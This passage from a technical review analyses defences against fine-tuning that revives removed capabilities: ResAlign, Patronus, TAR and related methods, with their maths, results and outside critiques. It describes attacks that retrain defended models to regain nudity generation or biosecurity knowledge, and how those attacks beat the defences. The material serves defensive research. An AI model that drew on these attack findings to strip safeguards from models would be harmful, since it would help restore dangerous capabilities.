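The harm loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the ordinary diffusion loss on unsafe pictures with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. Researchers call this gradient ascent. $R$ measures how far the model's noise predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The bracketed term is the harm the model regains when simulated fine-tuning moves its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta^{\text{FT}}$. Li and colleagues used 150 unsafe prompts for the harm loss and 140 harmless ones for $R$. Unlike Meta-Unlearning, ResAlign has no term that rewards damage to harmless abilities.

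The bracket would be a poor target on its own, because a model that is still harmful has little harm to regain. Collecting the terms gives

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{FT}})+\alpha R(\theta),$$

so for $\beta$ between 0 and 1 the developer minimises a weighted average of the harm before and after fine-tuning. The earlier example with a single weight, which gave the two harms equal importance, corresponds to $\beta=0.5$.

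### Why the exact hypergradient costs too much

The difficult part is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{FT}})$ with respect to the weights *before* fine-tuning. If the simulated user takes $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{FT}})=J^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{FT}}),\qquad J=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta H_t\big),$$

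where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at step $t$. In the one-weight example there was one step of size 0.1 and the curvature was 1, so $J$ was $1-0.1=0.9$. Twenty such steps would give $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12.

In an image generator, each factor is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Software can avoid writing out these matrices by working backwards through the training run, but it must then keep every intermediate state in memory. Li and colleagues found that an A100, a data-centre graphics card, could handle only three training steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way.

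The usual shortcut is to replace $J$ with the identity matrix, which means assuming that a small change in the starting weights carries over unchanged to the final weights. When Li and colleagues tried this, the inappropriate rate after benign fine-tuning was 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the method they adopted.

### The Moreau envelope approximation

Instead of following the training run, ResAlign makes an assumption about where it ends. It treats the fine-tuned weights as the best compromise between fitting the user's data and staying close to the released model:

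$$\theta^{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

The minimum value of this expression, as a function of $\theta$, is the Moreau envelope of the loss. The proximity coefficient $\gamma$ controls how far the weights may move, and a small value keeps them close to the start. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that people usually fine-tune diffusion models for few steps, which leaves the weights near their starting point. The simulated user still trains without a penalty on distance. The developer uses the formula only to compute the hypergradient.

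At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta^{\text{FT}})+\frac{1}{\gamma}(\theta^{\text{FT}}-\theta)=0 .$$

If $\theta$ moves slightly, $\theta^{\text{FT}}$ has to move as well to keep this equation true. The implicit function theorem gives the rate at which it moves, which is $(I+\gamma H)^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the final weights. The hypergradient $x$ therefore solves

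$$\Big(H+\frac{1}{\gamma}I\Big)x=b,\qquad b=\frac{1}{\gamma}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{\text{FT}}).$$

This equation contains only the final weights, so the developer can discard the intermediate ones.

### Solving for the hypergradient

$H$ is still far too large to invert, so ResAlign approaches the solution step by step with Richardson iteration. Starting from $x_0=0$, it repeats

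$$x_{k+1}=\gamma\,(b-Hx_k).$$

Each round needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which standard software can compute without forming $H$. Li and colleagues set $\gamma=1$ and stop after five rounds.

With a single weight, a curvature of 0.5 and $b=1$, the equation is $1.5x=1$, so $x=2/3$. The iterates are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. The error halves and changes sign each time, and the fifth value is about 3% too high. The first iterate is the same as the identity shortcut, and the later ones correct it for the curvature of the user's loss.

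The iteration converges only if that curvature is small enough. Each round multiplies the error by $-\gamma h$, where $h$ is the curvature, so the error grows whenever $\gamma h$ exceeds 1. With $h=1.5$, the iterates are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and 3.4375, which move further from the correct answer of 0.4 each round. In a model with many weights, the condition must hold in every principal direction, including the steepest.

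Li and colleagues observed that five rounds were enough, which suggests that convergence was not a serious problem at $\gamma=1$. They found larger values of $\gamma$ less stable and attributed this to greater variance in the estimate. Divergence along steep directions would also cause instability.

A second doubt concerns the choice of $\gamma$. For plain gradient descent with small steps, the true factor is roughly $1-\eta Th$, while the Moreau envelope formula gives roughly $1-\gamma h$ when $\gamma h$ is small. The two agree when $\gamma$ is close to $\eta T$, the learning rate times the number of steps. But $\gamma$ is 1, and $\eta T$ is only 0.003 even at the largest values ResAlign rehearses, $\eta=10^{-4}$ and $T=30$. With a curvature of $h=0.5$, the true factor is then about 0.9985, the shortcut gives 1, and the Moreau envelope formula gives 0.67.

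So for plain gradient descent, the shortcut is often more accurate than the formula. The formula may suit Adam better, since Adam takes much larger steps when gradients are small. Li and colleagues credit the good results to a more accurate hypergradient, but they do not compare either approximation with the exact value on a short run, where this would be feasible. They describe ResAlign as stable for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the formula turns into the shortcut, which did much worse, so the stable range presumably starts some distance above 0.

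### What ResAlign varies

In each round of unlearning, the developer copies the current weights several times and fine-tunes each copy with randomly chosen data and settings. The average of the resulting hypergradients, multiplied by $\beta$, joins the gradients of the other terms to update the original weights. The possible settings are:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ |
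| Number of steps | 5, 10, 20, 30 |
| Weights trained | all of them, or LoRA |
| Optimiser | plain gradient descent, Adam |
| Loss | ordinary diffusion loss, or DreamBooth's version, which also protects general knowledge |

That makes 96 combinations. Li and colleagues left out some that made training unstable, such as a high learning rate with many steps, so the rehearsal omits some of the runs that would change the model most.

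The simulated user's data consist of 100 prompts and a generated picture for each. Li and colleagues sampled the prompts from a pool that combines two sets of unsafe prompts with DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and pictures from real users of Stable Diffusion. ResAlign therefore rehearses fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data.

More simulated runs per round gave better protection but made unlearning slower. With one, three and five runs, the inappropriate rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was 0.092, 0.068 and 0.054, and unlearning took 44, 58 and 74 minutes.

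### Results after benign fine-tuning

All the fine-tuning results for ResAlign come from its developers, who also chose the baselines and the settings. They removed sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained all the U-Net's weights for 200 steps on either portraits and artworks from DreamBench++, a benchmark for personalised image generation, or 100 pictures from DiffusionDB that were not used in the rehearsal.

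Li and colleagues measured the inappropriate rate on 931 I2P prompts, using NudeNet as the detector. They measured the unsafe score on 200 prompts from another collection, using a different classifier. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Inappropriate rate: before | DreamBench++ | DiffusionDB | Unsafe score: before | DreamBench++ | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3598 | – | – | 0.1850 | – | – |
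| ESD | 0.0677 | 0.1661 | 0.2209 | 0.0100 | 0.0467 | 0.0817 |
| SafeGen | 0.1199 | 0.3154 | 0.3344 | 0.0650 | 0.1167 | 0.1333 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0183 | 0.1038 | 0.2975 | 0.0033 | 0.0317 | 0.1233 |
| LCFDSD, noise version | 0.0788 | 0.2238 | 0.2474 | 0.0150 | 0.0867 | 0.0950 |
| LCFDSD, latent version | 0.1833 | 0.2467 | 0.2832 | 0.0467 | 0.0917 | 0.1117 |
| ResAlign | 0.0014 | 0.0186 | 0.0687 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0550 |

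After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, AdvUnlearn had regained most of the original model's inappropriate rate, while ResAlign's rate was less than a quarter of AdvUnlearn's. ResAlign's simulated runs never exceeded 30 steps, but its rate stayed low when Li and colleagues continued fine-tuning to 500 steps, so the protection evidently extends to longer training.

ResAlign did not fully prevent revival. Assuming one picture per I2P prompt, the detector flagged about one picture before fine-tuning on DiffusionDB and 64 afterwards. ESD's inappropriate rate was more than three times ResAlign's, but its unsafe score was only about one and a half times as high, or roughly 16 flagged pictures on 200 prompts against ResAlign's 11.

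The training data may explain some of the difference between the two datasets. The publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that it contains no harmful images. DiffusionDB reflects whatever real users asked for. Li and colleagues treat their selection from it as benign but mention no comparable guarantee.

AdvUnlearn may also be an easy baseline to beat, because its developers designed it to withstand hostile prompts, not later training. Alam and colleagues also found that it could produce unsafe images after benign fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned its text encoder together with the U-Net, because the erasure is in the encoder. But a user who trained only the U-Net would leave the encoder unchanged.

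Li and colleagues separately report results for RECE, which repeats UCE's edit and is a harder comparison for ResAlign. Fine-tuning raised RECE's inappropriate rate from 0.043 to 0.074 on DreamBench++ and to 0.116 on DiffusionDB. The increase on DreamBench++ was 0.031, compared with 0.017 for ResAlign, but the increase on DiffusionDB was 0.073, barely more than ResAlign's 0.067. Most of ResAlign's advantage over RECE on DiffusionDB came from having removed more inappropriate content before fine-tuning.

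### What the ablation shows

To find out which parts of ResAlign matter, Li and colleagues added them one at a time and measured the inappropriate rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++:

| Version | Inappropriate rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning without rehearsal | 0.2266 | 18.24 |
| With the hypergradient | 0.1826 | 18.07 |
| With the hypergradient and varied data | 0.0322 | 18.35 |
| With the hypergradient, varied data and varied settings | 0.0186 | 18.18 |

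The hypergradient, whose mathematics takes up much of the paper, accounts for only about a fifth of the total reduction when the simulated fine-tuning uses fixed data. Varying the data accounts for nearly three quarters, and varying the learning rate, optimiser and other settings accounts for the small remainder.

These shares depend on the order in which Li and colleagues added the parts, and no version combines varied data with the identity shortcut on this dataset. On DiffusionDB, the rate of 0.16 with the shortcut suggests that the better approximation matters once the data vary, if the rest of the method was the same in that early trial. The ablation also omits the rates before fine-tuning, so part of the benefit of varied data might come from more thorough initial removal.

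The flatness explanation in Proposition 1 treats fine-tuning as a random movement of the weights, so it does not easily account for the importance of varied data. The result fits better with the idea that particular kinds of data push the model in particular harmful directions, and that the developer has to rehearse those directions.

Varying the weight $\beta$ also suggests that the estimated hypergradient is not enough by itself, and that the ordinary unlearning gradient is needed even if it has only a tenth of the weight. With $\beta=0.9$, the rates were 0.017 on DreamBench++ and 0.061 on DiffusionDB. With $\beta=1$, when the developer minimises only the harm after fine-tuning, they rose to 0.160 and 0.241. This is surprising, since the test measures harm after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues explain that training becomes unstable and no longer takes the model's current harmfulness into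 account.

### Settings outside the rehearsal

Varying the settings mattered more when the user's training method changed. Li and colleagues trained versions of ResAlign that rehearsed full fine-tuning, LoRA or both, then tested each against four methods. LyCORIS is a family of methods related to LoRA, and SVDiff trains only the singular values of the weight matrices, which are a small set of scaling factors. The inappropriate rates were:

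| Rehearsed method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LyCORIS | SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning only | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| LoRA only | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

Rehearsing only LoRA left the model more than three times as harmful after full fine-tuning as rehearsing full fine-tuning did. Rehearsing both gave nearly the best result in each column, including the two for methods that were not rehearsed in any version. Adding more methods to the pool helped further, and lowered the rate on DiffusionDB from 0.069 to 0.048 for DoRA, another variant of LoRA.

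Learning rates had less effect. In LoRA runs on DiffusionDB, the inappropriate rate stayed between 0.043 and 0.069 for learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, ten times the highest rehearsed rate. The optimiser mattered more, as the inappropriate rate was 0.012 with plain gradient descent and 0.069 with Adam. The Adam figure matches the main result to four decimal places, but Li and colleagues describe the main result as full fine-tuning with AdamW, so one of the two may be mislabelled.

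Li and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against ResAlign. It rewards the model for moving away from the released weights, in case ResAlign protects only weights close to them. After training on benign data, the rate was about 0.03 with DreamBench++ and 0.05 with DiffusionDB, close to the results of ordinary fine-tuning. After training on explicit pictures, it was 0.24, two thirds of the unedited model's rate.

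Harm was also low when ResAlign was applied to other base models. After LoRA training on DiffusionDB, the inappropriate rates for Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models were between 0.059 and 0.087. There are no results for undefended versions of these models, so it is unclear how much of the low harm is due to ResAlign.

### Comparison with IMMA and Meta-Unlearning

Li and colleagues compared ResAlign with the two older defences in the same benign tests:

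| Defence | DreamBench++ | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 0.0752 | 0.1321 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 0.1128 | 0.1515 |
| ResAlign | 0.0186 | 0.0687 |

The ResAlign paper gives two reasons for the difference: the older defences use the identity shortcut, and they rehearse with fixed data and settings. The ablation supports only the second reason. With its own hypergradient but fixed data, ResAlign scored 0.1826 on DreamBench++, worse than either IMMA or Meta-Unlearning. The first reason may not apply to Meta-Unlearning, because accounts conflict on how it computes its hypergradient.

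The test also favours ResAlign over IMMA and Meta-Unlearning, which simulate training on the content they are meant to block, whereas here the user trains on something else. Gao and colleagues found that Meta-Unlearning depends heavily on the erasure method it is built on, but the comparison gives it only one score per dataset. Even so, RECE, which simulates no fine-tuning, had lower rates than IMMA and Meta-Unlearning on both datasets.

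ResAlign is fairly cheap for a method that simulates training. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues measured the following:

| Method | Training time | Average graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 minutes | 12.4 GB |
| LCFDSD, noise version | 38 minutes | 20.3 GB |
| ResAlign | 58 minutes | 25.4 GB |
| AdvUnlearn | 210 minutes | 29.4 GB |
| Meta-Unlearning | 725 minutes | 35.7 GB |

Memory use peaks at about 56 GB, well above the average, when the software multiplies vectors by the Hessian. Most consumer graphics cards have less memory than this. Meta-Unlearning also took about six times as long as Aladawi and colleagues reported, so its running time probably depends on the implementation. The Moreau envelope calculation itself adds little time, since the version with the identity shortcut took 50 minutes.

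### Damage to harmless pictures

ResAlign's standard quality scores are close to the original model's. On COCO captions, FID rose from 16.90 to 18.18 and the CLIP score fell from 31.17 to 31.03. The noise version of LCFDSD, by contrast, had an FID of 47.21.

These scores provide little evidence about prompts close to the removed content, where gradient ascent causes visible problems. Li and colleagues found that the model often produces mosaics, grid-like streaks or distorted bodies for unsafe prompts, and sometimes for harmless prompts that resemble them. They warn that some of the images may upset people. A low nudity rate can therefore mean that the model drew no recognisable person.

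Replacing gradient ascent with ESD's loss makes the pictures more natural but the model less safe. Its inappropriate rate was 0.061 before fine-tuning and 0.118 after LoRA training on DiffusionDB. Plain ESD started from about the same rate but rose to 0.221, so rehearsal seems to have prevented more than half of the increase. The comparison isn't exact, because plain ESD went through full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

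In *Erasure or Erosion?*, an outside team (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects, though without any fine-tuning. They tested two versions of ResAlign, one tuned to preserve ordinary abilities and one tuned for safety. Both removed nudity completely on 200 I2P prompts. The team then rewrote the prompts to remove the nudity, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", and used a question-answering model to check how well the pictures matched the new wording. The score fell by 11% for the first version and 41% for the second, although their FIDs were almost the same, at 18.49 and 18.66.

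The milder version compares well with other methods that erase thoroughly. AdvUnlearn and SalUn also removed all the nudity, but their scores on the rewritten prompts fell by 65% and 74%. RECE removed 97.5% of it, and its score fell by 12%. Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested prompts that combine several objects, colours and positions. The average score on these fell by 2.8% for the milder version and 5.7% for the other version.

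### Patronus: rehearsing varied malicious attacks

Sampling many fine-tuning settings can also help defend against deliberate attackers. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from ResAlign's, assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and trains on explicit pictures. The defence, Patronus, protects both the U-Net and the decoder, which turns Stable Diffusion's compressed picture into pixels.

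In the first stage, the developers turn the decoder into a filter by training it to produce a blank image when the compressed picture is unsafe and to decode everything else normally. This filter doesn't depend on the prompt, and users can't remove it by deleting a line of code, as they did with Stable Diffusion's original filter. An attacker could still replace the decoder with an undefended one. Li, Pang and colleagues allow for this by testing the protected U-Net with the original decoder, and the protected decoder with the original U-Net; an attacker who has both original parts doesn't need to attack the defence.

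The second stage rehearses fine-tuning, first for the decoder and then for the U-Net. Each of its 1,500 rounds picks an optimiser, a learning rate from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ and a batch size from 4 to 30. A copy of the component then trains on unsafe pictures for 20 steps. After each step, the developers measure how far its output on other unsafe pictures is from a harmless target, which is a blank image for the decoder and a prediction of zero noise for the U-Net.

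Patronus trains towards a fixed target, a blank image, whereas IMMA and Meta-Unlearning raise the attacker's error. That error can grow without limit, and Patronus reports that the objective is hard to optimise. The distance to a blank image can't fall below zero, so training can converge. Patronus uses the identity shortcut for the hypergradient. To balance safety against ordinary performance, it uses the mixture of the two gradients with the smallest length. A small step against that mixture lowers both losses, unless the gradients cancel.

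Before any fine-tuning, Patronus reduced the attack success rate on I2P prompts to 3%, compared with 9% for ESD and 40% for the unedited model. Four human judges looked at five images for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any image was unsafe. On harmless prompts, the FID was 23.6, against 23.4 for the unedited model, and only 1% of the prompts triggered the defence.

The developers then fine-tuned the U-Nets on 200 explicit pictures and measured the CLIP score between unsafe prompts and the resulting images. A black image scores about 16. ESD reached 32.5 after one iteration and SafeGen reached 34.2 after ten, while Patronus stayed at about 17.5 for 500 iterations.

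The CLIP score exaggerates this contrast because it measures how well an image matches the whole prompt, not how much nudity it shows. An image of a clothed person in the right setting can score well, and ESD aims to produce roughly that, whereas Patronus aims for a blank image. In tests by Gao and colleagues, 50 steps of harmful training restored only part of the nudity in ESD models, so it seems unlikely that ESD fails completely after one iteration. Patronus's low score is more informative, because an image that matches almost nothing in the prompt can't show much of the unsafe content.

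Li, Pang and colleagues tested the limit of the protection. Attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 iterations did not break the defence, but with more of either, the model began to produce occasional unsafe images. The developers estimate that the defence raises the attacker's requirements tenfold in data and 25-fold in computation, though both started very low. Even the benign runs of Suriyakumar and colleagues lasted twice as long as 500 iterations, so a determined attacker could easily run more than that.

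The defence also weakened in tests on the separate components. When an attacker trained the protected decoder with Adam, its loss on unsafe images fell from 0.41 to 0.019 within 50 iterations and was still falling at the last measurement. The original decoder's loss on such images is about 0.003. With RMSprop, an optimiser not used in the rehearsal, the loss reached 0.022. Li, Pang and colleagues report that the decoder still couldn't produce unsafe images at these losses, but 50 iterations is too few to show where the loss would have settled.

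The protected U-Net gave mixed results when fine-tuned on 3,000 explicit pictures. With LoRA, the loss stayed above 1 at every rank from 8 to 256. A network that always predicts zero would have an average squared error of 1, because the noise has a variance of 1, so the LoRA runs had apparently not begun to undo the defence. Fine-tuning the full U-Net with Adam or RMSprop, however, brought the loss close to that of the original model. The developers count this as successful resistance because the loss stayed slightly higher, but a small gap in training loss is weak evidence that the model can't generate explicit pictures.

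As with ResAlign, the fine-tuning results for Patronus come only from its developers, and the two sets of tests are hard to compare. The Patronus experiments use malicious training and mostly report CLIP scores or training losses, while ResAlign's main results are detector rates after benign training. Patronus never rehearses harmless data, and its developers did not test whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens it. ResAlign's ablation gives some reason to think it might, since varied data contributed far more to ResAlign's protection than varied settings did.

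## Evidence from language models

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a similar defence for language models. Outside researchers have examined it much more closely than ResAlign or Patronus, and its developers now claim less for it than they first did. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed TAR to let a company publish a model's weights without making information about biological, chemical and cyber weapons easy to recover from them (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

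They measure that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert background knowledge, not weapons instructions. Random guessing gets about 25% right. A second benchmark, MMLU, tests general knowledge in 57 subjects.

### How TAR trains a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the training text.

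TAR starts from the open-weight model Llama 3 8B Instruct and has two stages. The first, called Random Mapping, assigns each token a fixed random vector. It then trains the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text point towards these vectors, while ordinary training on harmless text preserves other abilities. This reduces the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to an average of 61.6%.

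The second stage rehearses those attacks. In each of 750 rounds, a copy of the model goes through 64 steps of fine-tuning. The developers measure how the copy responds to hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and update the original weights accordingly. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

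where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The retain loss combines the cross-entropy on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

For biosecurity, TAR draws its simulated attacks from six configurations. Each trains on one of two collections of hazardous text, or on harmless text followed by hazardous text, at one of two learning rates. To save computation, TAR measures the loss at several points along a single simulated run, so one run covers attacks of several lengths. Training still used eight data-centre graphics cards.

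### A different goal for the attacked model

IMMA and Meta-Unlearning try to raise the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the equivalent for a language model, the attacker's loss shot up in the first few steps and then quickly fell. TAR therefore maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

which is highest when every token is equally likely. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

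Maximising cross-entropy and maximising entropy can lead to very different models. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the correct one is A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.001 and B a probability of 0.997 has a cross-entropy of 6.9, which would rise without limit as A's probability approached zero. Its entropy is only 0.02, because B has almost all the probability. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 1.39 and the highest possible entropy, also 1.39. Maximising entropy therefore gives training a definite end point, much like the blank image in Patronus. Diffusion models predict continuous noise values and have no vocabulary, so TAR's loss doesn't transfer to them directly.

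TAR computes its hypergradient with the identity shortcut, as Patronus does. Like ResAlign, it has no self-destruction term. Unlike ResAlign, it doesn't directly penalise harm before the attack in its second stage, and relies on Random Mapping to reduce that harm. Without Random Mapping, accuracy on biosecurity questions before an attack was 47.3% instead of 28.1%, but accuracy after the attacks was almost the same, at 35.5% and 35.2%. By contrast, when ResAlign minimised only the harm after fine-tuning, it did much worse even after fine-tuning.

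Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted two older defences to Llama 3. SOPHON, built for small diffusion models and image classifiers, left accuracy on general knowledge at 27.2%, barely above guessing. The method of Henderson and colleagues kept that accuracy at 49.1%, but biosecurity accuracy after the attacks averaged 50.6%. Better adaptations may have been possible, but the results suggest that an objective that works on small models can fail on a much larger one.

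### Results within 500 steps

The main tests used 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. All lasted 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the rehearsed ones. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text but doesn't rehearse fine-tuning. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and each arrow points from the score before the attacks to the average score after them.

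| Subject | Undefended | RMU | TAR | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR did far better than RMU, but it lowered general-knowledge accuracy by between 7.5 and 12.6 percentage points before any attack. Reducing the weight of the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1 raised general-knowledge accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also weakened the defence, raising biosecurity accuracy after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

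Results for the biosecurity attacks also varied widely around the average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or lower, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The most successful attack nearly restored the undefended model's accuracy of 70.5%. All eight used a training method or setting that was not rehearsed, although some other unrehearsed settings failed to break the defence. ResAlign also protected less well when it rehearsed only one fine-tuning method and the user chose another.

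Simulating attacks with more kinds of data helped TAR, as it had helped ResAlign. An early version failed against attackers who trained on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases. Adding such an attacker to the simulation cut accuracy after those attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy across all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Lengthening the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps also kept the real attacker's loss high for longer, whereas Meta-Unlearning had worked best with a single simulated step.

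TAR was much less effective at protecting a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety training. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often with TAR (31.4%) than with ordinary safety training (14.7%).

### Why the claim fell from 5,000 steps to 500

The first version of the paper, released under the same title in August 2024, made stronger claims. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported tests against 28 attackers and resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The later version claims resistance for "hundreds of steps". The developers attribute the change to two faults, both connected with problems that an outside team had found.

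One fault was in the test code. Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training examples into an order set by a random seed, but the library that Tamirisa and colleagues used was replacing their seeds with a default. The test attacks therefore presented the data only in orders that TAR's simulated attacks had already used. With this corrected, the defence still held consistently for 500 steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data.

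The other fault was that the retain set contained a good deal of the hazardous material TAR was supposed to remove, so training also taught the model some of it. The developers cleaned the data and trained new models.

TAR's average biosecurity accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% in the first version to 35.2% in the second. RMU's average also rose, from 57.7% to 64.9%, so the revised set of attacks was probably stronger. The increase for TAR therefore doesn't necessarily mean the new models are weaker.

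### Repeating the attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by an outside team, repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's released biosecurity model. The team ran each attack five times, training the model on hazardous text for 1,000 steps with the examples in a different order each time. The first TAR paper had reported accuracy near 25% for two of these attacks and about 45% for the third. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, and an attacker can try several times and keep the best model.

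This contradicts the first paper's claim about thousands of steps but not the later claim, since 1,000 steps is twice the limit that Tamirisa and colleagues now give.

Qi and colleagues also criticise the use of averages. In the original biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same text dataset with different settings, and the two most damaging attacks made up only one fourteenth of the average. For a defence against deliberate misuse, the worst result is a better guide than the average, because the attacker chooses the attack. ResAlign's main results are averages over three runs, which could hide a run that broke the defence.

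In a further test, Qi and colleagues trained the model only on text from TAR's own retain set, and much of its biosecurity knowledge returned. They conclude that TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it. However, the retain set came from a collection of biology texts that a language model had sorted, so it could have taught the model something relevant to biosecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues found no recovery after 500 steps on similar data, which suggests that the amount or manner of training matters too.

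Even without fine-tuning, the first released model could answer more questions correctly than the standard test showed. In that test, a program checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, and the model scored about 25%. It scored over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or another model read the full answers. The corrected model no longer has this weakness, but it responds badly to harmless biology questions. More generally, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models with defences against fine-tuning could still be made to give harmful answers without it.

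### When the attack breaks the model

Qi and colleagues noticed that the first few steps of an attack on TAR often produced very large gradients, and suspect that these changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. If so, an accuracy of 25% after an attack may mean that the model can no longer answer questions on any subject. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when hazardous knowledge stays low after an attack, general knowledge is low as well.

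Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured this by testing models every 100 steps during an attack. They multiply safety, which is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, by capability, which is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Their tamper resistance integral adds up this product over the whole attack:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt .$$

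The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the attack, not totals. A model that stays safe only by losing its abilities gets a low score.

TAR came last among eleven models tested with four attacks of 500 steps. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. An undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 0.316. TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability.

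These figures suggest that the model had almost completely broken down. A model that guessed would get a quarter of the questions right, for a safety of 0.75, a capability of about 0.25 and a score of about 0.19. TAR scored lower, and got only about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, presumably because it often chose none of the options.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that keeping an attacked model useful is the attacker's problem. Meta-Unlearning is designed to cause such damage, and the TRI would penalise it for succeeding. But the damage can also affect an innocent user whose data include some hazardous text. In TAR's one test of harmless adaptation, training on economics texts raised economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. That training was much milder than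 most of the attacks.

The TRI is a rough measure in other ways too. Each benchmark score is based on 100 questions, so small differences between models mean little. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3 Mini, which has no special defence against fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain this. A model that never learned much about biosecurity would score well for safety without being resistant to fine-tuning.

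### Reapplying the unlearning update

A provider that keeps the weights has another option, which is to let fine-tuning undo the unlearning and then repeat it. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed an unlearning method, K-FADE, that makes this cheap. K-FADE does not rehearse fine-tuning. Its basic step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta),$$

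where $\mathcal{L}_F$ rises as the model becomes worse at the hazardous text. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each change in the weights would affect the model's output on harmless text, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. $G$ is too large to compute exactly, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_F$ is $(1,1)$. If harmless output is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, $G$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. If we ignore $\lambda$ and set $\eta=1$, K-FADE moves the weights by $(0.01,1)$. To first order, this causes about half as much forgetting as moving them by $(1,1)$, but disturbs harmless output a hundredth as much.

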